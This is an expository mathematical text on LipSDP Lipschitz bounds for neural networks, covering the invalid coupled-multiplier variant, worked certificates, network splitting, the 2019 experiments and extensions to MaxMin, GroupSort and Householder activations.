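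In *All multipliers for repeated monotone nonlinearities* (2001), Kulkarni and Safonov derived the largest class of bounded linear operators that preserve positivity when the same increasing function acts on several signals. Multipliers that couple neurons come from this line of work and are valid for positivity. In 2002, however, they showed that stability multipliers do not in general preserve incremental positivity. For example, the changes in the ReLU pair above give $\Delta v^\top T \Delta z = -1 \cdot 0.5 = -0.5$, which is negative, even though $v^\top T z$ is at least 0 at each of the two inputs.

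Heath, Das and Carrasco (2025) note in *Multipliers for forced Lurye systems with slope-restricted nonlinearities* that dynamic multipliers can prove that a feedback loop has finite gain, which limits the size of the output relative to the input. They do not guarantee finite incremental gain, which is the Lipschitz property for signals. Heath and colleagues cite a loop with finite gain in which a small change in the input can still change the output greatly. The circle criterion, an older test, gives incremental guarantees but applies to fewer systems. LipSDP is similarly restricted because the couplings that would lower its bound are valid only for statements about one input at a time.

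### What remains of the 2019 results

Lemma 1 and the paper's two main theorems, which rely on it, are false for any $T$ with nonzero off-diagonal entries. LipSDP-Network therefore does not compute a Lipschitz bound, so its output cannot certify a robustness radius. Allowing more multipliers can only lower the program's minimum, and when some of those multipliers are invalid, a lower value is not evidence of a better bound. Fazlyab and colleagues nevertheless took it as a sign of accuracy that the version with all couplings gave values almost equal to a simple lower bound on the Lipschitz constant.

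LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer use diagonal multipliers, so the error does not affect them. When $T$ is diagonal, the lemma is the weighted sum of the single-neuron inequalities, and the rest of the proof holds unchanged. The paper used these two versions to compare LipSDP with other methods on networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, so that comparison remains valid, as do the paper's timings for networks with up to 50,000 hidden neurons.

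Later work has adopted the correction. Pauli and colleagues restated the theorem with a diagonal $T$ when they published their counterexamples. Hashemi and colleagues, including the 2019 paper's first author, also use only diagonal multipliers. *Novel Quadratic Constraints for Extending LipSDP Beyond Slope-Restricted Activations* (Pauli, Havens and colleagues, 2024) notes the error in a footnote and uses the name LipSDP for the program with a diagonal $T$.

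## The LipSDP matrix inequality

LipSDP combines the neuron constraints with the Lipschitz condition in a single matrix inequality. If $\rho$ satisfies this inequality, then $L = \sqrt{\rho}$ is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant. A semidefinite program finds the smallest such $\rho$.

### One hidden layer

Take the network $f(x) = W_2 \, \varphi(W_1 x + b_1) + b_2$ and two inputs that differ by $\Delta x$. The pre-activations change by $\Delta z = W_1 \Delta x$, the activations by some vector $\Delta v$, and the output by $W_2 \Delta v$. The bound $\sqrt{\rho}$ holds if $\lVert W_2 \Delta v \rVert_2^2 - \rho \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2$ is never positive. As a quadratic form, this expression is

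$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & 0 \\ 0 & W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix} .$$

The matrix in the middle is not negative semidefinite (unless $W_2 = 0$), because so far nothing connects $\Delta v$ to $\Delta x$. With $\Delta x = 0$ and a nonzero $\Delta v$, the form can be positive, although no network changes its activations when its input stays the same. The neuron constraints provide the missing connection. For slopes between 0 and 1, substituting $\Delta z = W_1 \Delta x$ into their weighted sum gives

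$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} 0 & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta x \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix} = 2 \, \Delta v^\top T (W_1 \Delta x - \Delta v) \ge 0 .$$

LipSDP adds the two matrices and requires the sum to be negative semidefinite:

$$M(\rho, T) = \begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T \\ T W_1 & -2T + W_2^\top W_2 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

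For general slope limits, the off-diagonal blocks gain a factor of $\alpha + \beta$, and the top left block becomes $-\rho I - 2\alpha\beta \, W_1^\top T W_1$.

The proof that $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a Lipschitz bound takes one line. Suppose $M(\rho, T) \preceq 0$ for some diagonal $T$ with nonnegative entries. Multiplying $M$ from both sides by the vector $(\Delta x, \Delta v)$ of any two inputs gives

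$$0 \;\ge\; \lVert W_2 \Delta v \rVert_2^2 - \rho \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 + 2 \, \Delta v^\top T (W_1 \Delta x - \Delta v) \;\ge\; \lVert W_2 \Delta v \rVert_2^2 - \rho \lVert \Delta x \rVert_2^2 .$$

The first step uses the matrix inequality, and the second drops a nonnegative term. So $\lVert f(x) - f(y) \rVert_2 \le \sqrt{\rho} \, \lVert x - y \rVert_2$ for all inputs $x$ and $y$. Since $M$ is linear in $\rho$ and $T$, minimizing $\rho$ subject to the matrix inequality is a semidefinite program.

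The smallest case is a single neuron, $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, where both weights are 1 and $T$ is a number $t$. The inequality then reads

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho & t \\ t & 1 - 2t \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 .$$

Up to signs, this is the small semidefinite program solved earlier, with its optimum at $t = 1$ and $\rho = 1$. If $t$ is too small, the neuron constraint cannot outweigh the output term, and if it is too large, the off-diagonal entries grow and $\rho$ must grow too.

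Larger networks behave in the same way. Whenever $2T - W_2^\top W_2$ is positive definite, the smallest permitted $\rho$ is the largest eigenvalue of

$$W_1^\top T \, (2T - W_2^\top W_2)^{-1} \, T W_1 .$$

Any multiple of the identity larger than $\tfrac{1}{2} \lVert W_2 \rVert_2^2 \, I$ therefore gives a finite bound. *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) argues this with $T = \tfrac{1}{2} \lVert W_2 \rVert_2^2 \, I$ itself, but the inverse does not exist for that choice. For the single ReLU neuron, it gives $t = 1/2$, and no $\rho$ then satisfies the matrix inequality.

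If no $T$ satisfies the matrix inequality for a given $\rho$, the Lipschitz constant may still be below $\sqrt{\rho}$, because the inequality must hold for every vector $(\Delta x, \Delta v)$, including those that no pair of inputs produces.

### The certificate for the two-neuron example

The function $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has $W_1 = (1, 1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1, -1)$. With $T = I$ and $\rho = 1$, the matrix is

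$$M(1, I) = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 \\ 1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} = -vv^\top, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ -1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

A matrix of the form $-vv^\top$ is negative semidefinite because its quadratic form is minus a square. Here the quadratic form is $-(\Delta x - p - q)^2$, where $p$ and $q$ are the changes in the two activations. The same square appeared in the earlier proof by hand. This certifies the Lipschitz bound $L = 1$, while the product of the weight norms gives 2.

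No other multiplier can give a smaller bound, since a feasible $\rho$ below 1 would prove a bound below the true constant, and many give a larger one. With $T = tI$, the smallest permitted $\rho$ is $t$ for $t \ge 1$, so $T = 2I$ certifies only $L = \sqrt{2}$. For $t < 1$ there is no solution, because the quadratic form at $\Delta x = 0$ and $\Delta v = (1, -1)$ equals $4 - 4t$, which is positive.

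Anyone can check such a certificate without trusting the solver that found it. Given $\rho$ and $T$, they only need to confirm that $T$ has no negative entries and $M$ has no positive eigenvalues, allowing for rounding errors.

### Several hidden layers

With more layers, each hidden layer needs its own constraints, and the output of one layer is the input of the next. Fazlyab and colleagues handle this by stacking the input and all activations into one long vector $\mathbf{x} = (x^0, x^1, \dots, x^{l-1})$ and defining two matrices:

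$$A = \begin{pmatrix} \mathrm{diag}(W_1, \dots, W_{l-1}) & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & I \end{pmatrix} .$$

Here $\mathrm{diag}$ places the listed blocks along the diagonal and fills the rest with zeros. Multiplying $\mathbf{x}$ by $A$ gives every pre-activation in the network, apart from the biases. Multiplying it by $B$ drops the input and leaves every activation. With the biases stacked into a vector $b$, all the hidden layers together become one equation, $B\mathbf{x} = \varphi(A\mathbf{x} + b)$, which has the form of a single large layer. The constraint from the previous section applies to it directly, and the matrix inequality is

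$$\begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} -2\alpha\beta T & (\alpha+\beta) T \\ (\alpha+\beta) T & -2T \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} A \\ B \end{pmatrix} + \mathrm{diag}(-\rho I, \, 0, \, \dots, \, 0, \, W_l^\top W_l) \preceq 0 .$$

The first matrix contains the neuron constraints, and the second contains the Lipschitz condition. The second matrix's first block corresponds to the input and its last block to the last hidden layer. The proof is the same as for one layer, with the stacked difference $\Delta\mathbf{x}$ in place of $(\Delta x, \Delta v)$.

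Written out for two hidden layers and slopes between 0 and 1, the inequality is

$$\begin{pmatrix} -\rho I & W_1^\top T_1 & 0 \\ T_1 W_1 & -2T_1 & W_2^\top T_2 \\ 0 & T_2 W_2 & -2T_2 + W_3^\top W_3 \end{pmatrix} \preceq 0 ,$$

where $T_1$ and $T_2$ are the parts of $T$ that belong to the two layers. The block $T_1 W_1$ links the first hidden layer to the input, and $T_2 W_2$ links the second to the first. The corner blocks are zero because the input reaches the second layer only through the first. However deep the network, nonzero blocks appear only on the diagonal and next to it.

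The layers are coupled, though, because $T_1$ has to suit both $W_1$ and the condition that $T_2$ imposes on the next layer. The program optimizes all the multipliers together, which is why its bound is tighter than one obtained by bounding each layer separately and multiplying.

Other papers write the inequality in different forms that give the same bound. *ECLipsE* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2024) divides it by $\rho$ and maximizes $F = 1/\rho$, so the bound is $\sqrt{1/F}$. *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Syed and Hu, 2025) also gives the output its own row and column, which replaces the product $W_l^\top W_l$ with $W_l$.

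Changing the second matrix adapts the program to related questions. Fazlyab and colleagues point out that the program can also use the norm $\sqrt{x^\top P x}$ for a positive definite matrix $P$, which for inputs means replacing $\rho I$ with $\rho P$. *ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) extends the certificate to chosen input and output coordinates and to any set of consecutive layers.

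A similar change helps with classifiers. Replacing $W_l$ with the difference between its rows for classes $t$ and $j$ directly bounds how much the gap between those two scores can change. The resulting bound $L_{tj}$ is at most $\sqrt{2}\,L$, because doubling both $\rho$ and $T$ in the original certificate gives a valid certificate for the difference. The certified radius against class $j$ is the score gap divided by $L_{tj}$, and this radius is at least as large as the one from $L$. This method requires solving one semidefinite program for each pair of classes.

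### LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer

The matrix inequalities of the two valid variants, LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer, differ only in $T$, which LipSDP-Layer restricts to blocks of the form $T_i = \lambda_i I$. One of the classifiers in the 2019 paper has 784 inputs and hidden layers of 100, 50 and 20 neurons. For this network, LipSDP-Neuron has 171 unknowns and LipSDP-Layer has 4, counting $\rho$, and the matrix has 954 rows in both variants.

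Rescaling a neuron in $g$ shows what the extra unknowns are good for. Since $\mathrm{ReLU}(2z) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(z)$, the same function is

$$g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \tfrac{1}{2} \, \mathrm{ReLU}(2x - 2) ,$$

now with $W_1 = (1, 2)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1, -\tfrac{1}{2})$. LipSDP-Neuron still certifies $L = 1$, with $T = \mathrm{diag}(1, \tfrac{1}{4})$. The smaller second weight compensates for the larger values in the second neuron. LipSDP-Layer has to give both neurons the same weight $t$. The inequality then requires $t \ge 5/8$ and $\rho \ge 5t/2$, so the best it can do is $\rho = 25/16$, or $L = 1.25$. The weight-norm product rises from 2 to 2.5.

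Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019) demonstrate their published code on a larger example, a random network with 2 inputs, hidden layers of 10, 30 and 20 neurons, and 2 outputs. LipSDP-Neuron gives a bound of 36.482, and LipSDP-Layer gives 39.839, which is only 9% higher.

### Why LipSDP-Layer is never worse than the weight-norm product

For slopes between 0 and 1, the weight-norm product corresponds to one particular choice of multipliers. The proof uses an identity that holds for any two vectors:

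$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta v \rVert_2^2 = \lVert \Delta z - \Delta v \rVert_2^2 + 2 \, \Delta v^\top (\Delta z - \Delta v) .$$

The last term is the neuron constraint with equal weights. The square before it is nonnegative, so the constraint term is at most $\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta v \rVert_2^2$.

Now set $T_i = \tau_i I$, where $\tau_i = \lVert W_{i+1} \rVert_2^2 \cdots \lVert W_l \rVert_2^2$ is the product of the squared norms of all later weight matrices. Let $\Delta x^i$ be the part of the stacked vector that belongs to layer $i$, and let $\Delta z^i = W_i \Delta x^{i-1}$. The constraint term of layer $i$ satisfies

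$$2\tau_i \, (\Delta x^i)^\top (\Delta z^i - \Delta x^i) \;\le\; \tau_i \lVert W_i \Delta x^{i-1} \rVert_2^2 - \tau_i \lVert \Delta x^i \rVert_2^2 \;\le\; \tau_{i-1} \lVert \Delta x^{i-1} \rVert_2^2 - \tau_i \lVert \Delta x^i \rVert_2^2 .$$

When we add this up over all hidden layers, the intermediate terms cancel and leave $\tau_0 \lVert \Delta x^0 \rVert_2^2 - \tau_{l-1} \lVert \Delta x^{l-1} \rVert_2^2$. The output term $\lVert W_l \Delta x^{l-1} \rVert_2^2$ is at most $\tau_{l-1} \lVert \Delta x^{l-1} \rVert_2^2$, so it cancels against the second part. The whole quadratic form is therefore at most

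$$(\tau_0 - \rho) \, \lVert \Delta x^0 \rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $\tau_0$ is the square of the weight-norm product. Setting $\rho = \tau_0$ satisfies the matrix inequality. The program minimizes $\rho$, so its bound cannot exceed the product. Syed and Hu give the same multipliers in their scaling.

The proof drops the term $\lVert \Delta z - \Delta v \rVert_2^2$, which is zero only if every neuron passes on its full change. Without this term, the proof uses only the fact that the activation never increases distances, which is also the only property of the activation that the weight-norm product bound uses. For $g$ in its original form, these multipliers are $T = 2I$ with $\rho = 4$. Keeping the term lowers $\rho$ to 2 for the same $T$, and optimizing $T$ lowers it to 1.

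The two bounds can also coincide. For $f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ both equal 1, the true constant.

### Splitting a deep network into pieces

The matrix inequality grows with the total number of neurons, so for very deep networks Fazlyab and colleagues split the network into sub-networks of a few layers each, compute a bound for each one, and multiply the results. The product is a valid bound because the Lipschitz constant of a composition is at most the product of the constants of its parts, and an activation between two sub-networks contributes a factor of at most 1. The sub-networks share no weights, so their bounds can be computed in parallel.

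Splitting the network never gives a tighter bound than the full program, and usually gives a looser one. If $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ are feasible for two consecutive pieces, we can multiply the first piece's inequality by $\rho_2$, give the activations at the cut the multiplier $\rho_2 I$, and add the second piece's inequality. By the identity above, the result is a certificate for the whole network with $\rho = \rho_1 \rho_2$. If each piece contains a single weight matrix, splitting gives the weight-norm product.

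The loss comes from reducing each piece to one number. The bound for the first piece limits the length of the change at the cut but not its direction, so the bound for the second piece has to cover the worst direction, even if the first piece can never produce a large change in that direction. Cutting $g$ between its two weight matrices raises the bound from 1 to 2.

Splitting the random network from Fazlyab and colleagues' code into two equal pieces raises the LipSDP-Neuron bound from 36.482 to 37.668, or 3.3%. This case is probably favorable to splitting because the code draws all weights between 0 and 1/2, so contributions from different neurons never cancel, and the directions in which successive layers stretch most are nearly aligned. A network with 500 hidden layers split into pieces of five has 99 cuts, and a 3.3% increase at each would make the final bound about 24 times larger.

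*Lipschitz constant estimation for general neural network architectures using control tools* (2024) splits the inequality layer by layer without this loss by introducing an unknown matrix at each transition, which carries information about directions as well as lengths. The bound is then the same wherever the cuts are, but there are more unknowns to solve for.

### The 2019 experiments

Fazlyab and colleagues tested LipSDP mainly on classifiers for MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. They trained networks with five hidden layers to above 97% test accuracy and compared LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer with SeqLip and with CPLip, their name for Combettes and Pesquet's method. LipSDP-Neuron gave tighter bounds than SeqLip and CPLip.

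SeqLip multiplies the product of the weight norms by a correction factor for each hidden layer. According to Luo and colleagues, this factor depends on how well the dominant directions of the two neighboring weight matrices can line up and how strongly those directions dominate. For $g$, each weight matrix has only one direction and the best overlap is 1/2, so SeqLip also gives a bound of 1. In deeper networks, SeqLip computes the factor for each hidden layer separately, while LipSDP optimizes over all layers at once.

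The 2019 paper goes further and claims that the bounds almost coincide with the true Lipschitz constants. The evidence is a comparison with $\lVert W_l \cdots W_1 \rVert_2$, the norm of the Jacobian when all neurons are on, which the paper treats as a lower bound on the constant. But there may be no input that turns all neurons on. Take

$$f(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x) .$$

This function equals $x$, so its Lipschitz constant is 1, yet $W_2 W_1 = 2$ because the two neurons are never active at the same time. The norm of the weight product can therefore exceed the true constant, though it is a lower bound on both the pattern bound and the LipSDP bound, which ignore the biases. The MNIST comparison shows that LipSDP came close to the lowest value it could have returned for those weights, but not how close it came to the true constant, which a later section covers.

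The same qualification applies to a smaller test on Iris, a dataset of flower measurements with three classes. For a network with 99% test accuracy, the authors plotted limits on how far the output can move when the input moves by at most 0.01. The LipSDP limits were close to those from $\lVert W_l \cdots W_1 \rVert_2$, while those from CPLip and the weight-norm product were considerably wider.

#### Robust training

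In experiments on MNIST networks with one hidden layer and at least 95% accuracy, two robust training procedures led to lower LipSDP bounds than ordinary training. Both procedures have a parameter $\epsilon$ that sets the largest allowed change to any pixel. PGD-Train searches for adversarial perturbations by gradient steps and trains on the perturbed images. LP-Train minimizes an upper bound on the loss over all permitted perturbations, derived from a linear program.

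A smaller bound does not prove that a network's true Lipschitz constant is smaller, since the gap between bound and constant may differ from one network to another. Certification, however, uses the bound rather than the true constant. The authors computed certified distances around every correctly classified test image for networks with three hidden layers and 97% accuracy, and they describe the resulting guarantees for the robustly trained networks as non-vacuous. They report these distances as the largest permitted change per pixel. The numbers look small because changing all 784 pixels by $\epsilon$ moves the image a Euclidean distance of $\sqrt{784}\,\epsilon = 28\epsilon$, so a Euclidean radius of 1 only covers changes of up to about 0.036 per pixel.

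Greater robustness came with lower accuracy. In networks with 50 hidden neurons, test accuracy fell as $\epsilon$ increased, and the Lipschitz bound dropped when accuracy did.

Networks with leaky ReLU had larger LipSDP bounds than ReLU networks of the same shape trained to the same 97% accuracy. This difference must come from the trained weights, because leaky ReLU has the narrower slope interval, and for fixed weights a narrower interval can only lower the bound or leave it unchanged.

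#### Run times

The authors solved the semidefinite programs with MOSEK, a commercial solver, on a 9-core computer with 16 GB of memory. The table gives some of the running times in seconds. They split the deep networks into pieces of five hidden layers.

| Network | LipSDP-Neuron | LipSDP-Layer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hidden layer, 500 neurons | 5.22 | 2.85 |
| 1 hidden layer, 1,000 neurons | 27.91 | 17.88 |
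| 1 hidden layer, 3,000 neurons | 734.63 | 473.25 |
| 5 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 20.33 | 3.41 |
| 100 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 135.85 | 40.39 |
| 500 hidden layers of 100 neurons | 707.56 | 216.49 |

On networks with a single hidden layer, LipSDP-Neuron took about 140 times as long when the number of neurons increased sixfold. For 3,000 neurons, LipSDP-Layer reduced the time by only about a third, even though it has 2 unknowns instead of 3,001, because the solver still handles a matrix of the same size.

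Splitting greatly reduced the computation needed for deep networks. The network with 500 hidden layers and 50,000 neurons took slightly less time than the single layer with 3,000. The solver never handled more than five layers at once, so this time is for the looser, split bound. Later work concentrates on solving the full inequality faster or approximating it with less computation. One method, EP-LipSDP, turns it into an eigenvalue problem that needs much less memory and, according to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (2026), has the same optimal bound.

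## MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations

LipSDP as described so far needs slope bounds for each neuron's activation function. MaxMin, GroupSort and Householder activations, which are popular in certifiably robust networks, have no such bounds because they act on groups of coordinates rather than on one coordinate at a time.

For a pair of pre-activations, MaxMin is

$$\mathrm{MaxMin}(z_1, z_2) = \big(\max(z_1, z_2), \; \min(z_1, z_2)\big) .$$

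GroupSort divides a layer's pre-activations into groups of equal size $m$ and sorts each group. MaxMin is the case $m = 2$. Some papers sort in ascending order and others in descending order, but the choice does not affect the bounds because the next weight matrix can undo a fixed reordering.

The Householder activation uses a vector $v$ of length 1, which the network can learn during training:

$$\varphi(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } v^\top z > 0 , \\ (I - 2vv^\top) z & \text{if } v^\top z \le 0 . \end{cases}$$

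The matrix $I - 2vv^\top$ reflects a vector across the hyperplane perpendicular to $v$. The Householder activation leaves inputs on one side of this hyperplane unchanged and reflects inputs on the other side. When $v = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$, the reflection swaps the two coordinates, so the activation is MaxMin.

### Why certified networks use them

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes the most common way to build a network with a known Lipschitz bound, which is to give every layer a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 so that the whole network's constant is also at most 1. Computing a certificate then takes a single forward pass. But the network still has to separate the classes by a wide margin, which requires its output to change about as fast as the bound allows. No matrix in the Jacobian product of such a network can lengthen a vector, so if one layer shortens a gradient,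 later layers cannot restore its length. ReLU shortens gradients whenever it switches a neuron off. Luo and colleagues credit Anil and colleagues (2019) with finding that a network with norm-constrained weights must preserve the gradient norm at every layer to remain expressive.

GroupSort preserves the gradient norm because its Jacobian, wherever it exists, is a permutation matrix, and permuting a vector's entries doesn't change its length. The Householder activation also preserves the gradient norm, because its Jacobian is either the identity or a reflection.

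The absolute value function shows the difference between ReLU and MaxMin. A ReLU network can compute $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ with weights $W_1 = (1, -1)^\top$ and $W_2 = (1, 1)$, both of norm $\sqrt{2}$. Scaling both matrices to norm 1 gives $|x|/2$. With MaxMin, the weights $W_1 = (1, -1)^\top/\sqrt{2}$ and $W_2 = (1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$ have norm 1 and give exactly $|x|$.

Splittgerber (2026), in *ExLipBaB*, cites proofs that ReLU networks with constrained layers cannot approximate certain functions. GroupSort networks do not have this problem. *Deep backward multistep high-order regression methods* (2026), a paper on solving differential equations, uses the fact that GroupSort networks with Lipschitz bound $K$ can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant $K$ on the cube $[-R, R]^d$ to within $2RK\varepsilon$.

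If the weight matrices also preserve gradient norms, the Lipschitz constant is 1 and doesn't need to be estimated. However, Pauli et al. (2024) point out that developers train many MaxMin networks without weight constraints because the constraints make training too difficult. For these networks, the product of the weight norms is a valid but loose bound, so a method like LipSDP would be useful.

### Why slope limits fail

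As shown earlier, an output coordinate of MaxMin can change while the input coordinate with the same index stays fixed, so MaxMin does not satisfy any finite slope limits.

Running LipSDP on a MaxMin network with slope limits 0 and 1 can produce a false certificate. Take $W_1 = (1, 0)^\top$, $W_2 = (0, 1)$ and no biases. With MaxMin, this network computes $\min(x, 0)$, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. LipSDP assumes a diagonal slope matrix, and $W_2 D W_1 = 0$ for every diagonal $D$, so it returns a bound of 0.

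The convex formulation of Fazlyab and colleagues, which covers softmax, does not help either, because it requires the activation to be the gradient of a convex function. MaxMin is the gradient of a function whose curvature ranges from $-1$ to 1, so that function is not convex. Using $-1$ and 1 as slope limits only reproduces the fact that MaxMin never increases distances. GroupSort with larger groups may not be the gradient of any function. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) notes that its Jacobian need not be symmetric, and the Jacobian of a gradient always is.

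### Rewriting MaxMin with ReLUs

An obvious repair is to express MaxMin through ReLU, which has slope limits. Since $\max(z_1, z_2) = z_2 + \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$ and $\min(z_1, z_2) = z_2 - \mathrm{ReLU}(z_2 - z_1)$, MaxMin has the form $Hz + G\,\mathrm{ReLU}(Wz)$ with

$$H = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & -1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix} .$$

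This is a small residual network, because the term $Hz$ bypasses the ReLUs. Pauli and colleagues call the resulting program LipSDP-RR. Applied to MaxMin alone, it returns $\rho = 2$, or $L = \sqrt{2}$, although the true constant is 1.

The slope matrix explains where the extra factor comes from. If the two ReLUs have chord slopes $d_1$ and $d_2$, the matrix that turns input changes into output changes is

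$$H + GDW = \begin{pmatrix} d_1 & 1 - d_1 \\ d_2 & 1 - d_2 \end{pmatrix} .$$

LipSDP allows each slope to take any value between 0 and 1, including $d_1 = d_2 = 1$. Both rows of the matrix are then $(1, 0)$, so it maps the input change $(1, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, increasing its length by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. But the two ReLUs receive opposite inputs, $z_1 - z_2$ and $z_2 - z_1$, so they are never both active. Their slopes always add up to 1, even when the input change crosses the line $z_1 = z_2$ and each slope can be a fraction. With $d_2 = 1 - d_1$, the matrix is symmetric with eigenvalues 1 and $2d_1 - 1$, so its norm is 1.

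So $\rho$ cannot be below 2, and a short calculation confirms that 2 is enough. Let $a$ and $b$ be the changes in the two inputs, and $p$ and $q$ the changes in the two ReLU outputs. With $T = I$, the quadratic form that must not be negative is

$$2(a^2 + b^2) - (b + p)^2 - (b - q)^2 - 2p(a - b - p) - 2q(b - a - q) = (a - p)^2 + (a + q)^2 .$$

In a deep network, this loss can occur at every activation layer. Pauli and colleagues tested networks with five and eight layers, and wherever they could compute the LipSDP-RR bound, it was larger than even the product of the weight norms.

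The fault lies in using two ReLUs that the program treats as independent, since a single one is enough. With $r = \mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 - z_2)$,

$$\mathrm{MaxMin}(z_1, z_2) = (z_2 + r, \; z_1 - r) .$$

Now a single slope $d$ appears in both rows, and the matrix has the rows $(d, 1-d)$ and $(1-d, d)$, whose norm is 1 for every $d$ between 0 and 1. LipSDP applied to this form returns $\rho = 1$. Writing $\Delta r$ for the change in $r$, and $\Delta z$ and $\Delta v$ for the changes in the input and output of MaxMin, we even get an identity:

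$$\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta v \rVert_2^2 = 2 \, \Delta r \, (\Delta z_1 - \Delta z_2 - \Delta r) .$$

The right side is twice the usual ReLU constraint. So for MaxMin, the slope limits of the single ReLU are equivalent to the activation never increasing distances. Larger groups need a sequence of such comparisons, which makes the network bigger. Splittgerber warns that rewriting activations as ReLU networks sharply increases the computation needed to analyze them.

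### Constraints from lengths and sums

Pauli and colleagues instead derived constraints for the activations themselves. They call the resulting program LipSDP-NSR, where NSR means "not slope-restricted". For GroupSort, the constraints are based on two properties of each group.

1. Sorting never increases distances, so $\lVert \Delta v \rVert_2 \le \lVert \Delta z \rVert_2$.
2. Sorting preserves the sum of the group, so $\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v = \mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is the vector of ones.

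The second property is obvious. The first holds because the squared distance between two vectors is the sum of their squared lengths minus twice their inner product. Sorting both vectors leaves their lengths unchanged and, by the rearrangement inequality, cannot decrease their inner product, so it cannot increase the distance between them.

For example, MaxMin leaves $(3, 1)$ unchanged and turns $(0, 2)$ into $(2, 0)$. The input change is $\Delta z = (3, -1)$ and the output change is $\Delta v = (1, 1)$. The entries of each vector sum to 2, and the squared length falls from 10 to 2. The ReLU constraint fails for the second coordinate, where $\Delta v_2(\Delta z_2 - \Delta v_2) = 1 \cdot (-1 - 1) = -2$.

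To use both properties in a semidefinite program, Pauli and colleagues write them as quadratic expressions. The first becomes $\lVert \Delta z \rVert_2^2 - \lVert \Delta v \rVert_2^2 \ge 0$, and they multiply it by a weight $\lambda \ge 0$. The second implies $(\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z)^2 - (\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v)^2 = 0$. Since this is an equation, its weight $\gamma$ can have either sign. Adding the two gives

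$$\Delta z^\top T \Delta z - \Delta v^\top T \Delta v \ge 0 \qquad \text{with} \qquad T = \lambda I + \gamma \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top .$$

The matrix $T$ weights changes in the group's sum by $\lambda + m\gamma$ and changes that keep the sum constant by $\lambda$. A MaxMin layer has two unknowns for each pair of neurons, so it has as many unknowns as neurons, as in LipSDP-Neuron.

Within a single group, no other symmetric $T$ satisfies this inequality for all inputs. If two nearby inputs have the same order, then $\Delta v = P \Delta z$ for a permutation matrix $P$, and $T - P^\top T P$ must be positive semidefinite. Its trace is zero, and a positive semidefinite matrix with trace zero is zero, so $T = P^\top T P$ for every permutation matrix $P$. Therefore all diagonal entries of $T$ are equal to each other, and so are all off-diagonal entries.

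The equal sums provide two more equations, because the product of the old and new sums also equals the square of either one:

$$\begin{aligned} 2\nu \, (\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v)(\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z - \mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v) &= 0 , \\ 2\tau \, (\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z)(\mathbf{1}^\top \Delta v - \mathbf{1}^\top \Delta z) &= 0 . \end{aligned}$$

With $P = \nu \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ (from here on, no longer a permutation) and $S = \tau \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$ for each group, the complete constraint of Pauli and colleagues is

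$$\begin{pmatrix} \Delta z \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix}^{\!\top} \begin{pmatrix} T - 2S & P + S \\ P + S & -T - 2P \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} \Delta z \\ \Delta v \end{pmatrix} \ge 0 .$$

For a whole layer, $T$, $S$ and $P$ are block diagonal, with one block per group. The resulting constraint replaces the slope constraint in the LipSDP matrix inequality. Everything else stays the same, including the proof that $\sqrt{\rho}$ is a Lipschitz bound.

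#### The Householder version

The Householder activation does not preserve sums in general, but it preserves everything perpendicular to $v$. This is easiest to see from the equivalent formula

$$\varphi(z) = (I - vv^\top) z + v \, |v^\top z| .$$

The activation replaces the component of $z$ along $v$ with its absolute value and leaves the rest unchanged. The absolute value function never increases distances, so the activation doesn't either. Because the rest is unchanged, $(I - vv^\top)\Delta v = (I - vv^\top)\Delta z$, where $\Delta v$ is again the change in the output and $v$ alone is the reflection vector. Pauli and colleagues prove the corresponding quadratic equations by separately checking the cases where both inputs, one input or neither is reflected.

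The constraint has the same form as for GroupSort, with $I - vv^\top$ in place of $\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$:

$$T = \lambda I + \gamma (I - vv^\top), \qquad P = \nu (I - vv^\top), \qquad S = \tau (I - vv^\top) .$$

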